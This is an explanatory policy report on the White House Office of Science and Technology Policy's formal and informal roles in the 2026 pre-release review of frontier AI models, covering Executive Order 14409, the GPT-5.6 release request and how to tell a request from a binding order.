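# How the Office of Science and Technology Policy shapes pre-release review of frontier AI models in the United States

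## What the Office of Science and Technology Policy is and why models are reviewed before release

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is a small White House office that advises the President on science and technology and coordinates federal agencies' work in those fields. Congress created it in 1976. It covers subjects ranging from research budgets and orbital debris to quantum computing and artificial intelligence.

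In pre-release review, government examiners test an AI model for dangerous abilities, above all the ability to break into computer systems, before its developer offers it to the public. The review covers frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model, and the government's main civilian testers work in the Commerce Department, not in OSTP. But in June 2026, news reports named OSTP as one of two White House offices that had asked OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, to limit the release of its model GPT-5.6.

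### The founding statute

Long before OSTP existed, Presidents took scientific advice through informal contacts and through boards that the next President could dissolve. President Nixon dissolved the White House science advisory structure of his day, and Congress responded by putting the function into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2023). That 1976 law, the *National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act*, is still the office's charter, with later amendments.

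Congress gave the director one primary function: to advise, within the Executive Office of the President, on the technical side of "issues that require attention at the highest levels of Government". Beyond that the director has four standing duties:

- advising the President on scientific considerations in areas of national concern, including national security and homeland security;
- evaluating the scale, quality and effectiveness of federal work in science and technology;
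- helping the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the President's budget, to review research spending across the agencies;
- helping the President to lead and coordinate federal research programmes.

The director must also gather timely information about significant developments in technology, start studies and technology assessments, and advise the National Security Council when asked. Frontier AI fits easily under any of these duties.

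The Act also leaves room for "such other functions and activities as the President may assign", so a President can give the director work that nobody foresaw in 1976, such as a part in reviewing AI models. But this wording creates no power over private companies. The director may use private organisations' services, equipment and information only "with their consent". Even federal agencies are "authorized", not required, to provide information that the director considers necessary. Under this Act, an OSTP official therefore has to ask a developer for its test results.

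### Staff and money

The office is very small for a federal office. The White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026), a chapter of the budget proposal for fiscal year 2027, requests $7.965 million and 33 full-time equivalents, a measure of hours worked rather than headcount. About $7 million of that would pay for salaries and benefits. The request would keep funding at the level of the previous two years, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing document for a July 2026 hearing. The committee put staffing in fiscal year 2025 at 24 full-time equivalents.

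More people work at OSTP than these figures show, because the office relies heavily on civil servants on loan from other agencies, staff on temporary assignment from universities or state governments, and fellows often paid by scientific societies or foundations. The Congressional Research Service found that in February 2020 the office had 25 political and career staff, 34 civil servants on loan, four people on temporary assignment from outside and five fellows. A staff list from October 2022 named 136 people, about three times the 46 full-time equivalents in that year's budget request. The headcount in 2026 is probably well above 33 for the same reason. AI developers who deal with OSTP may well be talking to someone paid by another agency.

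### One person, two posts

The President nominates the OSTP director and the Senate confirms the appointment. The current director is Michael Kratsios, who was the government's chief technology officer in President Trump's first term and later a managing director at the company Scale AI. The Senate confirmed him in March 2025 by 74 votes to 25, as GovCIO Media reported in *Kratsios Brings AI, 5G, Future Tech to OSTP Forefront*. He was still in office on November 2, 2026, when Donovan (2026) criticised his account of American research in *What's Really Behind the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?*

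Kratsios also holds a separate White House post, Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, usually shortened to science adviser. People often use that name for the OSTP director too, but the posts differ. Congress created the directorship and controls its budget. The President may give the assistant post to the director, give it to someone else or leave it empty, and the appointment needs no Senate vote.

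Presidents have usually appointed the same person as OSTP director and assistant to the President. George H. W. Bush, Clinton, Obama and Biden did so, but George W. Bush and Trump, in his first term, did not. The appeal of combining the posts is fairly clear, because they bring different advantages. The director has a staff, an appropriation and a remit set by law. The assistant may have more status and better access to the President, can give confidential advice, and manages the National Science and Technology Council, the cabinet-level body that coordinates science policy across agencies.

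Congress can call a Senate-confirmed director to testify more easily than a close presidential adviser. The executive branch has claimed that Congress cannot compel such advisers to testify, although the Congressional Research Service notes that congressional committees, and the only court to address the question directly, have rejected that claim. The House Science Committee listed Kratsios, under the title of OSTP director, as the only witness for its July 22, 2026 hearing.

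It also affects AI review. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump gave the science adviser a consulting role and did not mention OSTP. This hardly matters in practice while Kratsios holds both posts. If a later President split them, the adviser would keep the role under the order, and OSTP would have no formal part in it.

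### What the office lacks

OSTP has no power to make rules for companies. A regulator gets that power from a statute, and the 1976 Act does not grant it. The Act gives the office administrative powers to appoint staff, hire consultants and sign contracts for studies. The director can also hold hearings to learn what agencies and the public think about national needs. But the Act grants no power to subpoena witnesses or to inspect or fine companies, so the office has no enforcement staff.

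The office has no laboratory for testing models, and the roughly $1 million left in its budget after staff pay would cover little of the cost of one. It relies on the Science and Technology Policy Institute, a research centre that the National Science Foundation funds, for outside analysis.

OSTP also does not control what other agencies spend and only advises on their budgets. Early in the yearly budget process, it writes a memorandum on research priorities with OMB, then advises agencies as they draft their proposals. It does not review those proposals before they go to OMB, but it comments again while OMB and the agencies negotiate. The President, the OMB director and the Cabinet make the final choices. OSTP could argue for, but not impose, a smaller budget for an agency that ignored it.

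Most of what the office publishes is guidance. In October 2022, for instance, it issued a *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which set out five principles for the design and use of automated systems that companies were free to disregard. In *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), a transcript from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kratsios called OSTP a "wonky policy office" that few people have heard of.

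At the same event John Hamre, the think tank's president, explained why such an office still ends up at the centre of AI policy. He argued that federal departments grew up around separate subjects such as agriculture, diplomacy and defence, but AI cuts across all of them, so only the President's own office can set policy for it. The official White House web page *Office of Science and Technology Policy* describes the director as leading White House efforts on AI. OSTP works through access, coordination and persuasion, and depends on other bodies to run tests or issue legal orders.

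### The other bodies involved

Six of them come up repeatedly in the review of AI models.

- The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) is the White House office for cybersecurity policy. Congress created its head's post in the defence authorisation act for 2021, and the White House requested $17.1 million for it in fiscal 2027, about twice OSTP's budget.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Defense Department's agency for signals intelligence and for the security of sensitive government systems. Under Executive Order 14409 its director decides which models have passed a classified threshold of cyber capability.
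- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under agreements with their developers. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps the operators of hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure. It can issue binding directives, but to federal agencies and not to AI developers.
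- The Treasury leads a new clearinghouse through which government and industry are to find and patch software flaws. It also shares with NSA and CISA the task of designing the framework for early access to models.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, licenses the export of sensitive goods, software and technology. It has what OSTP lacks, legal authority over companies and penalties to back it.

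### How pre-release review arose

The federal government first imposed a duty on frontier developers through Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defense, to require companies that trained the largest models to share certain safety test results with the government. Companies did not have to wait for the government's consent after reporting. The order also led to the creation of the U.S. AI Safety Institute at NIST, which was to evaluate advanced models.

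President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Kratsios later told the CSIS audience that fear had driven Biden's policy and that the order had set "very weird, arbitrary limits around pre-deployment testing". But about sixteen months after the repeal, he held the science adviser's role in a new scheme for examining models before release.

Testing continued after the repeal of Executive Order 14110. In August 2024, the institute had signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda set the terms for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. Because these agreements were voluntary, they could continue without the order, but this also led to weaknesses.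 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the agreements covered only two companies and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

The Trump administration kept the institute but renamed it CAISI, dropping the word "safety". CAISI continued testing, though many had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI development, and it published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. By spring 2026 it had also renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the administration's AI policy, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

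In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with such a jump in hacking ability that the company gave it only to selected organisations to secure their own software. The size of the jump is debatable. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (June 2026) found a real advance in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The administration had already changed course by then. In *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, a *Fortune* article of May 6, Goldman (2026) traced the change to concern about what Mythos could do, along with broader fears about cyberattacks and misuse.

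On the same day, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said on television that officials were studying an executive order under which future models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". He compared the process to the approval of a new drug. Rumman Chowdhury, a former U.S. science envoy for AI, told Goldman that this was a complete reversal and that she worried evaluations would become a political tool. Her worry had some basis, because the administration had labelled Anthropic a national security threat after the company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Anthropic was fighting that label in court. Even if the administration had a political motive, the Epoch AI result suggests that the security problem was real.

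Meanwhile, on May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by NIST. Like the two earlier agreements, they allow for evaluation before release and further testing afterwards. CAISI said it had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Pre-release testing was therefore routine before any new order, but the number of evaluations does not measure how often a test led a developer to change or delay a release.

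CAISI was also doing this work with little money and unsettled leadership. In January 2026, Congress had set aside up to $10 million for its expansion, and the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, considered it underfunded compared with its counterparts abroad. The administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million. Its new director, Chris Fall, had arrived at the end of April, after officials removed his predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, within days of the appointment.

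On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models. The order stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised mandatory licensing or preclearance, so it did not include the drug-style approval that Hassett had described four weeks earlier.

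## What the office can do before a release, formally and informally

OSTP's clearest formal role in pre-release review comes from two phrases in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, both of which require other officials to consult Kratsios as science adviser. The office's other formal tools, such as writing national strategy, are broader and slower. Its informal tools, such as calling a developer, are faster but leave little record.

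### The two consultation clauses

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability and design a voluntary framework for early access to models. For both tasks, they had to consult the White House chief of staff, the science adviser and the Commerce Department. As science adviser, Kratsios could therefore comment on what the benchmark should measure, where the threshold should be and what the government should ask of developers.

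The order also requires consultation about individual models. In the Federal Register text, the NSA director determines whether a model is a covered frontier model in consultation with the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and other Defense Department representatives, "as appropriate". This is the only place where the order connects the science adviser with one company's unreleased model. The wording is ambiguous, because "as appropriate" might apply only to the Defense representatives or to everyone on the list. If it applies to everyone, the NSA director could leave the science adviser out.

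A duty to consult gives the adviser a chance to speak before the decision, but no vote or veto. To comment sensibly on a designation, he would need to see some of the test results, which the order does not guarantee him. If he objects, the NSA director can designate the model anyway, and the adviser can then only take the matter to the chief of staff or the President. The order does not prescribe a form for the consultation, so a phone call would do, and nobody has to keep a record of it. A developer could not use the order to sue over a missed consultation, because section 5 rules out any enforceable right against the government.

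The science adviser, Kratsios, appears in two places in the EO, both in section 3, while the national cyber director appears in five. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, by Horizon, an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, overstates his role when it describes him as a consulted or reviewing party "across much of the EO". The Congressional Research Service lists the adviser next to the agencies that had to produce the benchmark and the framework, so a hurried reader could mistake him for a joint author.

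The White House completed the framework in early August, so the consultation on its design presumably took place. What Kratsios or his staff contributed is unknown. The White House had still not published it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

### Memorandum 11

On June 5, 2026, three days after signing the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which covers the use of AI by the military and the intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the secretaries of defense and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. The memorandum names the science adviser as someone to consult on this work.

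That work could include joint testing, which might bring government staff into contact with a model before its release. But Horizon describes voluntary partnerships with companies to protect models from attackers, including rivals who copy a model by training another on its answers. The partnerships are not meant for deciding when a model goes on sale.

Kratsios has a stronger role in another part of the memorandum, where he and OMB co-lead a "compute roadmap", a plan to ensure that national security agencies have enough computing power to run advanced AI. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, does not put him in charge of anything. The roadmap matters to developers who want to sell to those agencies, but it gives him no say over public releases.

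### Writing the strategy

OSTP has more control over strategy than over any test. Kratsios was one of the architects of the administration's main statement on AI, *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, released in July 2025. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. At a House hearing on January 14, 2026, Kratsios testified that his office coordinates the plan's implementation across the government (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*).

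The plan affects developers through the agencies that test their models. At the same hearing, Representative Jay Obernolte, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, praised it for tasking CAISI with developing standards and evaluating frontier models. CAISI's testers can therefore cite a presidential strategy that OSTP oversees when they ask a company for access. That work predates the plan, however, as the institute had signed its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic almost a year earlier, under Biden.

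The plan also called for NIST to remove references to bias and discrimination from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organisations in many countries consult. Kratsios defended the idea at the hearing, saying that NIST should be "depoliticized", according to IAPP (2026), the privacy professionals' association. He called reliable standards "absolutely important" and said NIST had an important role in developing ways to measure models, but he did not endorse a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law.

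The plan is limited because its instructions apply only to agencies, so a developer cannot violate it. Agencies can also be slow to follow it, and OSTP has no budget to reward or punish them.

In May 2026, in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director*, an interviewer asked Kratsios how he kept agencies from acting separately when OSTP did not control their budgets. He first cited the yearly memorandum on research priorities that he writes with Russ Vought, the director of OMB. The federal government spends about $200 billion a year on research and development, and he said such memos "essentially direct agencies on what to prioritize". For other subjects, he said, his office writes national strategies that set out what actions agencies should take.

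Calling this "direct" overstates it, because OSTP only advises on budgets. Much of the memo's force probably comes from Vought, whose office negotiates the agencies' budgets. A memo could also encourage agencies to spend more on the science of testing in a later budget, but that would be too late to affect the review of a model due out next month.

The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capability, but in the same interview Kratsios said the government needed to be able to evaluate models across many domains, because a future model might be very good at tasks related to biological or nuclear threats. He added that the administration had also called for building this capacity in its legislative proposal to Congress.

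He was less clear about who should regulate a general-purpose model. He says regulation should follow the use, so the Food and Drug Administration should regulate an AI diagnostic tool and the Federal Aviation Administration should regulate a drone. This works well for finished products, but a frontier model has no single use at release. When the interviewer asked whether companies with both civilian and military customers needed a framework of their own, he talked about testing capacity and did not name a regulator.

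### Public consultations and committees

OSTP can also publish a request for information, a notice that invites anyone to comment on a policy question. It issued one in February 2025 to gather ideas for the Action Plan. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published its reply as *Securing American AI Leadership*. The finished plan recommended further requests to identify rules that hold back AI, as GovCIO Media reported in *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. OSTP followed with a request on regulatory reform in September 2025.

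Despite their name, these notices do not require a company to hand over anything. Developers can use them to put their views of pre-release testing on the record, and outsiders can read what companies asked for. The notices are too slow and too general to affect a particular release.

Committees give OSTP a more regular way to influence other agencies. The United States has no science ministry, and Kratsios told the Milken Institute audience that his office was the one place that could make sure "all the pieces of government are talking to each other". Formally, this coordination happens in the National Science and Technology Council, which the science adviser manages. He can put model testing on its agenda and press departments to agree on a position. But its members run their own departments, and Executive Order 14409 assigns the council no task, so agencies can carry out the whole review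 without it.

Kratsios also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, with the investor David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI. Its members include Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team tasked with keeping the US safe*. Kratsios can use the council to talk to people who run AI companies without approaching them formally. It also gives those people a recognised way to advise the President on the rules for their own products.

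### A doubtful claim about testing standards

One article, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, credits OSTP with a much more direct role, reporting that the office "is actively working on testing standards". If this is true, OSTP helps decide what a model must pass.

The evidence for this claim is weak. The article attributes other claims about the framework to Politico and Axios, but it gives no source for this one. The claim could describe the consultation that the order requires, or it could be a loose version of the June report about GPT-5.6. That report, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), said that OSTP approached OpenAI while "the administration" built a framework for testing, but it did not attribute the framework to OSTP. Executive Order 14409 assigns the benchmark to the Treasury,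 the NSA and CISA, and OSTP has no laboratory to develop one. Until a named official or a document confirms the claim, it is safer to describe OSTP as consulted on the tests than as setting them.

### Access, meetings and requests

The office's informal influence begins with access to the President. If Kratsios persuades Trump, he can give agencies orders that OSTP cannot. The best documented example is the Action Plan, which Kratsios calls "our report to the president" and Trump released as the policy of the whole government.

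Such access is hard to observe from outside. At the January hearing, Democrats pressed Kratsios about the government's use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and he declined to say whether he had recently discussed the matter with the President. Other people also have access to the President, and some of them used it successfully in May 2026, when Trump was about to sign an order on frontier models.

OSTP can also bring companies together. On December 18, 2025, Kratsios, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and an Energy Department under-secretary met representatives of 24 technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They discussed the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to federal science, as Long (2025) reported in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*. Such meetings let officials and companies get to know each other before any dispute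 over a release. But the companies had a commercial reason to attend this one, and its subject was not model safety. Five months later, ONCD hosted a briefing for developers on the White House's plans for model review.

Officials can also make informal requests of developers. OSTP and ONCD reportedly asked OpenAI in June 2026 to slow the release of GPT-5.6. Axios relied on one source for OSTP's involvement. The Next Web's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* says more vaguely that the request "emerged from conversations" with the two offices.

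Other agencies' powers give such a request more weight. Fortune (2026) reported that early that month, the Commerce Department had issued export controls that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two of its best models. OpenAI's managers therefore knew that a department with legal authority could restrict access to a model. Campus Technology lists further sources of federal leverage, including procurement, research funding and classified contracts.

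OSTP has none of these powers, and Kratsios has been careful about the limits of what his office can do. In January a congressman asked him what authority his role gave him over state AI laws, and he replied that most of that work would fall to Commerce. He referred questions about the Grok contract to the agency that handles federal purchasing. Axios' account of the GPT-5.6 request does not mention a threat by either White House office. The timing makes it reasonable to infer, but does not establish, that OpenAI felt pressure from the Commerce directive.

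### How the order came to be voluntary

The drafting of Executive Order 14409 is a good test of OSTP's influence because the main question was how much power the government should have over a release. In early May 2026, Politico reported that the White House was considering a vetting system that might require the largest AI developers to submit new models to the government before release. Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council made his comparison with drug approval the next day. The White House soon backed away from the idea, according to *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026), a follow-up story reposted by the blog Simple News Channel.

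On May 19, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Reflection AI and other companies on a draft order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, reported that the order would let intelligence and other agencies review advanced models before release under a voluntary framework. Trump planned to sign it on May 21.

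Trump cancelled the signing that day, when some of the invited executives were already on their way to Washington (Fortune, 2026). Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, he had spoken with Zuckerberg, Sacks and Elon Musk, the head of xAI. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that Sacks hated the order too (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). OpenAI supported the order, according to a Politico account cited in SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026).

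Trump's objections to the order's text are a more likely cause of the postponement than scheduling problems. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, and he mentioned competition with China. Some of the people who spoke to Nextgov for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not make the ceremony, which may also have been true.

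Trump signed a revised order in private on June 2. It allows up to 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The change greatly reduced what developers lose by participating, since they miss sales and fall behind competitors while a finished model awaits release. It also left examiners less time, and the Congressional Research Service warned that a review might be too short to identify the risks.

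Accounts conflict on whether the scrapped draft was mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* described a mandatory 90-day review that gave the government formal authority to evaluate models. By that account, the technology industry turned a binding rule into a voluntary one in twelve days. But Particle.news' *Trump Postpones AI Executive Order After Tech Leaders Raise Concerns* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reporting, says the draft asked developers for up to 90 days and expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. The four people who spoke to Nextgov in May and the sources behind the Reuters story also expected a voluntary framework.

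The evidence for a voluntary draft is better because it comes from several people who knew of the plans before the signing fell through, while The Next Web does not name a source for its version. The two accounts might also describe different stages. Officials were certainly discussing compulsory vetting in early May, and Axios later reported that infighting over how "restrictive and mandatory" the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks. Most likely, the administration had dropped compulsory vetting before May 21, and the objections after that date shortened a review that was already voluntary.

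OSTP barely appears in this story. Horizon reports that many White House offices contributed to the order and that ONCD led much of the drafting. OSTP was probably among them, since the final text gives its director two consulting roles, but none of the accounts cited here names Kratsios as a participant in the May dispute.

Kratsios's public statements are broadly consistent with the order. He had criticised Biden's rules on testing before release, and in mid-2025 he had suggested that the Energy Department, the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies could evaluate chemical, biological and nuclear risks from AI. The order also avoided mandatory requirements, and it let the head of an intelligence agency decide which models it covers. This agreement does not show that he wrote any of the order or secured any of its terms.

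### Rivals for influence

In June 2026, *Inside the White House's AI power center*, an Axios guide to the people running AI policy, profiled Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council. It also discussed National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross at some length, but did not mention Kratsios or OSTP. The omission suggests that people inside the administration did not think of Kratsios first. It does not prove that he lacked influence, and later that month Axios named OSTP as one of the offices behind the GPT-5.6 request.

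Bessent's influence grew out of the fear that Mythos could damage the banks. He called together the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model, and Amazon later went to him with its concerns about Anthropic's safety. Executive Order 14409 made his role formal by giving the Treasury responsibility for the clearinghouse and a share in designing the benchmark and the framework. The Treasury had to consult Kratsios on the benchmark and the framework, but it did not need his agreement.

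Cairncross is OSTP's closest competitor, because he also runs a small White House office that coordinates agencies. The order gives him the better position, because Section 3 requires consultation with the chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director", so Cairncross speaks for the President's most senior aide as well as for himself. Kratsios has accepted this division of labour, at least in public. In May he told the Milken Institute audience that protecting government and private systems using Mythos was a "cyber-response question" for the national cyber director to run.

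Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in the response to AI, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had moved too slowly. Cairncross's head of policy was also about to leave. A White House spokeswoman told Axios that the two men were working closely together.

The National Economic Council is a different kind of rival. Hassett publicly suggested compulsory testing, yet Baasch, on the same council, was continuing the work of Sacks and of Sriram Krishnan, another departing adviser, which included pushing for federal law to override state AI laws. A developer could therefore have heard quite different views of regulation from within the council.

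Accounts of Wiles's role differ. Axios wrote in June that she was not usually involved in day-to-day AI policy, though she had helped to reopen contact with Anthropic. Horizon, citing press reports, credited her with pushing for the voluntary approach. After she left the post, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* called her the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months and said she had coordinated the departments and agencies working on AI. One might expect OSTP to do that job. The accounts are compatible if her role grew over the summer, or if she settled disputes between agencies and left the details to others.

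In late September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A few days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" that would reach out to AI companies, among others, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). He chose three other officials to lead it with Clayton, but not Kratsios. Like OSTP, the force has no statutory authority over companies, as Stan (2026) noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

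On November 9, Stephen Miller replaced Wiles as chief of staff (Whisnant, 2026, *Stephen Miller takes over Trump White House as Susie Wiles shifts roles*) and so inherited that post's consulting role under Executive Order 14409. Kratsios kept his own consulting role, while Sacks had already given up his daily White House role. Kratsios may have gained influence by staying, since officials who want technical advice have fewer colleagues to ask.

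## How to tell a request from a binding order or an approval

In June 2026, two AI developers held back their best models after hearing from the federal government. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer because the Commerce Secretary had threatened it with criminal penalties. OpenAI at first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said in its launch announcement that the government had requested this. Only Anthropic faced a known legal penalty for refusing, although reporters described both companies' models as restricted.

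A developer has no legal obligation to comply with a request. A binding order is a command backed by legal authority and penalties for disobedience. An approval is permission, such as a licence, that a developer legally needs before release.

People use words like "approve" loosely. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies in the preview, but OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on July 8, reported that the later wide launch had the administration's "green light". A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet about a week earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had written on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise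 AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The two officials' statements are consistent. Commerce had required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5, so Anthropic needed the department's permission. No agency is known to have imposed a similar requirement on GPT-5.6.

### The five questions

Five questions are enough to tell whether most government messages about a release are requests, binding orders, or approvals. A developer should ask the sender to answer them in writing.

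1. Who signed it? An official can bind a company only with power that comes from the law, usually from a statute. The Commerce Secretary has such power over exports, while the OSTP director and the national cyber director have none over AI releases. If nobody signed anything and the message came by phone, it is probably a request.
2. Which statute or regulation does it cite? Officials who mean to bind a company normally name the law that lets them. An executive order is not enough by itself. The developer should also check any testing agreement it has signed, since it may have taken on duties by contract.
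3. What does it command? "You must" followed by a specific act is an order. An offer to meet, or an expression of concern, is not. The reader should also look for the models, users and dates that the message covers.
4. What penalty follows refusal? The penalty has to be a legal one, such as a fine or a prosecution. A developer that loses an official's goodwill has suffered a real cost, but has not broken any law.
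5. Can the company appeal? Someone who receives a binding order or a refused application can usually ask a higher official or a court to look again. A request leaves nothing to appeal, because the company can decline it.

The answers will not always agree. An official may cite a law that does not support the order, or may lack the power to give it. In such cases, the company should usually look to the penalty when deciding how to act in the short run, and to the cited law when judging whether it could win in court.

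### Why the executive order does not bind developers

An executive order is a written instruction from the President to the officials who work for him. He can use one to command a private company only under a power that the Constitution or Congress has given him. The Supreme Court enforced this limit in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), when it ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills by executive order.

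Executive orders that bind companies do so through a statute, as Biden's order on AI did through the Defense Production Act. In Executive Order 14409, Trump cited no particular statute as the source of his authority, only "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America", the usual opening wording.

The rest of the Federal Register text fits this reading. Every "shall" that demands action has an official as its subject. For instance, the Treasury Secretary "shall form" the clearinghouse, and the Attorney General "shall prioritize" the prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers. The criminal laws in that last instruction already bound private people before Trump signed the order, and the instruction changes prosecutors' priorities without changing what is a crime.

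Section 3(b) uses different wording for developers. It describes a voluntary framework through which they "would be able to" ask the government whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. A developer that does none of this has not violated the order.

Section 3(c) explicitly bars reading section 3 as authority for compulsory licensing, preclearance or permitting of the development or release of new AI models. The order does not define these terms, but in ordinary use licensing and permitting require a developer to get government permission, and preclearance requires officials to approve a particular release beforehand. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of June 12 credited David Sacks with ensuring that the order was voluntary.

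Section 3(c) only limits how officials may read section 3, so Axios overstated its effect in July when it wrote that the order "bars" any mandatory federal licensing. If the NSA told a developer that the framework obliged it to hand over a model, the developer could point to section 3(c) and refuse. But the clause does not affect powers that agencies hold under other laws, which section 5(a)(i) expressly preserves. It did not stop Commerce from imposing a licence requirement on Anthropic under export-control law ten days after Trump signed the order. A President can also amend or revoke the clause by signing another order.

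Section 5(c) states that the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the United States, its agencies or its staff. Most executive orders include similar wording, but here it affects the protections in Section 3(b), which promises developers confidentiality and intellectual property protection and limits early access to 30 days. If examiners kept a model for 45 days or leaked its details, the developer could not sue for a breach of the order. It would need another basis for a lawsuit, such as a contract with the testing agency or trade secret law.

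The clause also covers claims against "any other person", so a competitor or a worried citizen cannot use the order to sue a developer for skipping the review. Section 5(c) does not affect rights from other sources, so a developer can still invoke the Constitution or a statute.

### When a court will treat a message as an order

Agencies sometimes announce a decision informally and later deny that it bound anyone. Courts usually resolve such disputes under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 law under which people challenge federal agencies. With some exceptions, the APA allows challenges only to "final agency action". The leading test for finality comes from *Bennett v. Spear*, a 1997 U.S. Supreme Court case.

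In the case, Oregon ranchers and irrigation districts who stood to lose water sued over a Fish and Wildlife Service biological opinion on how a federal water project would affect endangered fish. The government argued that the opinion was not final because it did not conclusively settle how the water would be allocated. On its face, the opinion was advice from one federal agency to another, but the Court let the suit go ahead because the opinion changed what the agency running the project could lawfully do.

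In *Army Corps of Engineers v. Hawkes* (2016), the U.S. Supreme Court restated the two conditions from *Bennett*. First, the action must complete the agency's decision-making and not be "merely tentative or interlocutory". Second, it must determine rights or obligations, or have legal consequences.

An official who phones a developer to ask for a few more days of testing meets neither condition. A firm White House request to limit a release might complete somebody's decision-making, but it still fails on legal consequences if the developer may lawfully refuse. The developer would therefore struggle to challenge the request under the APA, though in law it has no need to, since it can say no. (Whether pressure can make such a request compulsory in practice is a separate matter.)

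The format of a message matters little in deciding whether it is a binding order. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in an online post that no military contractor, supplier or partner "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The government later asked the court to assume that he had not meant it, since he lacked the power to issue such a broad order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), dated August 27, rejected that argument. The court treated the post as final agency action because the head of the department had stated a settled position that took effect immediately, and the department could enforce it by quietly declining to hire contractors who disobeyed. The court also found the post unlawful, because the government conceded that no statute supported it.

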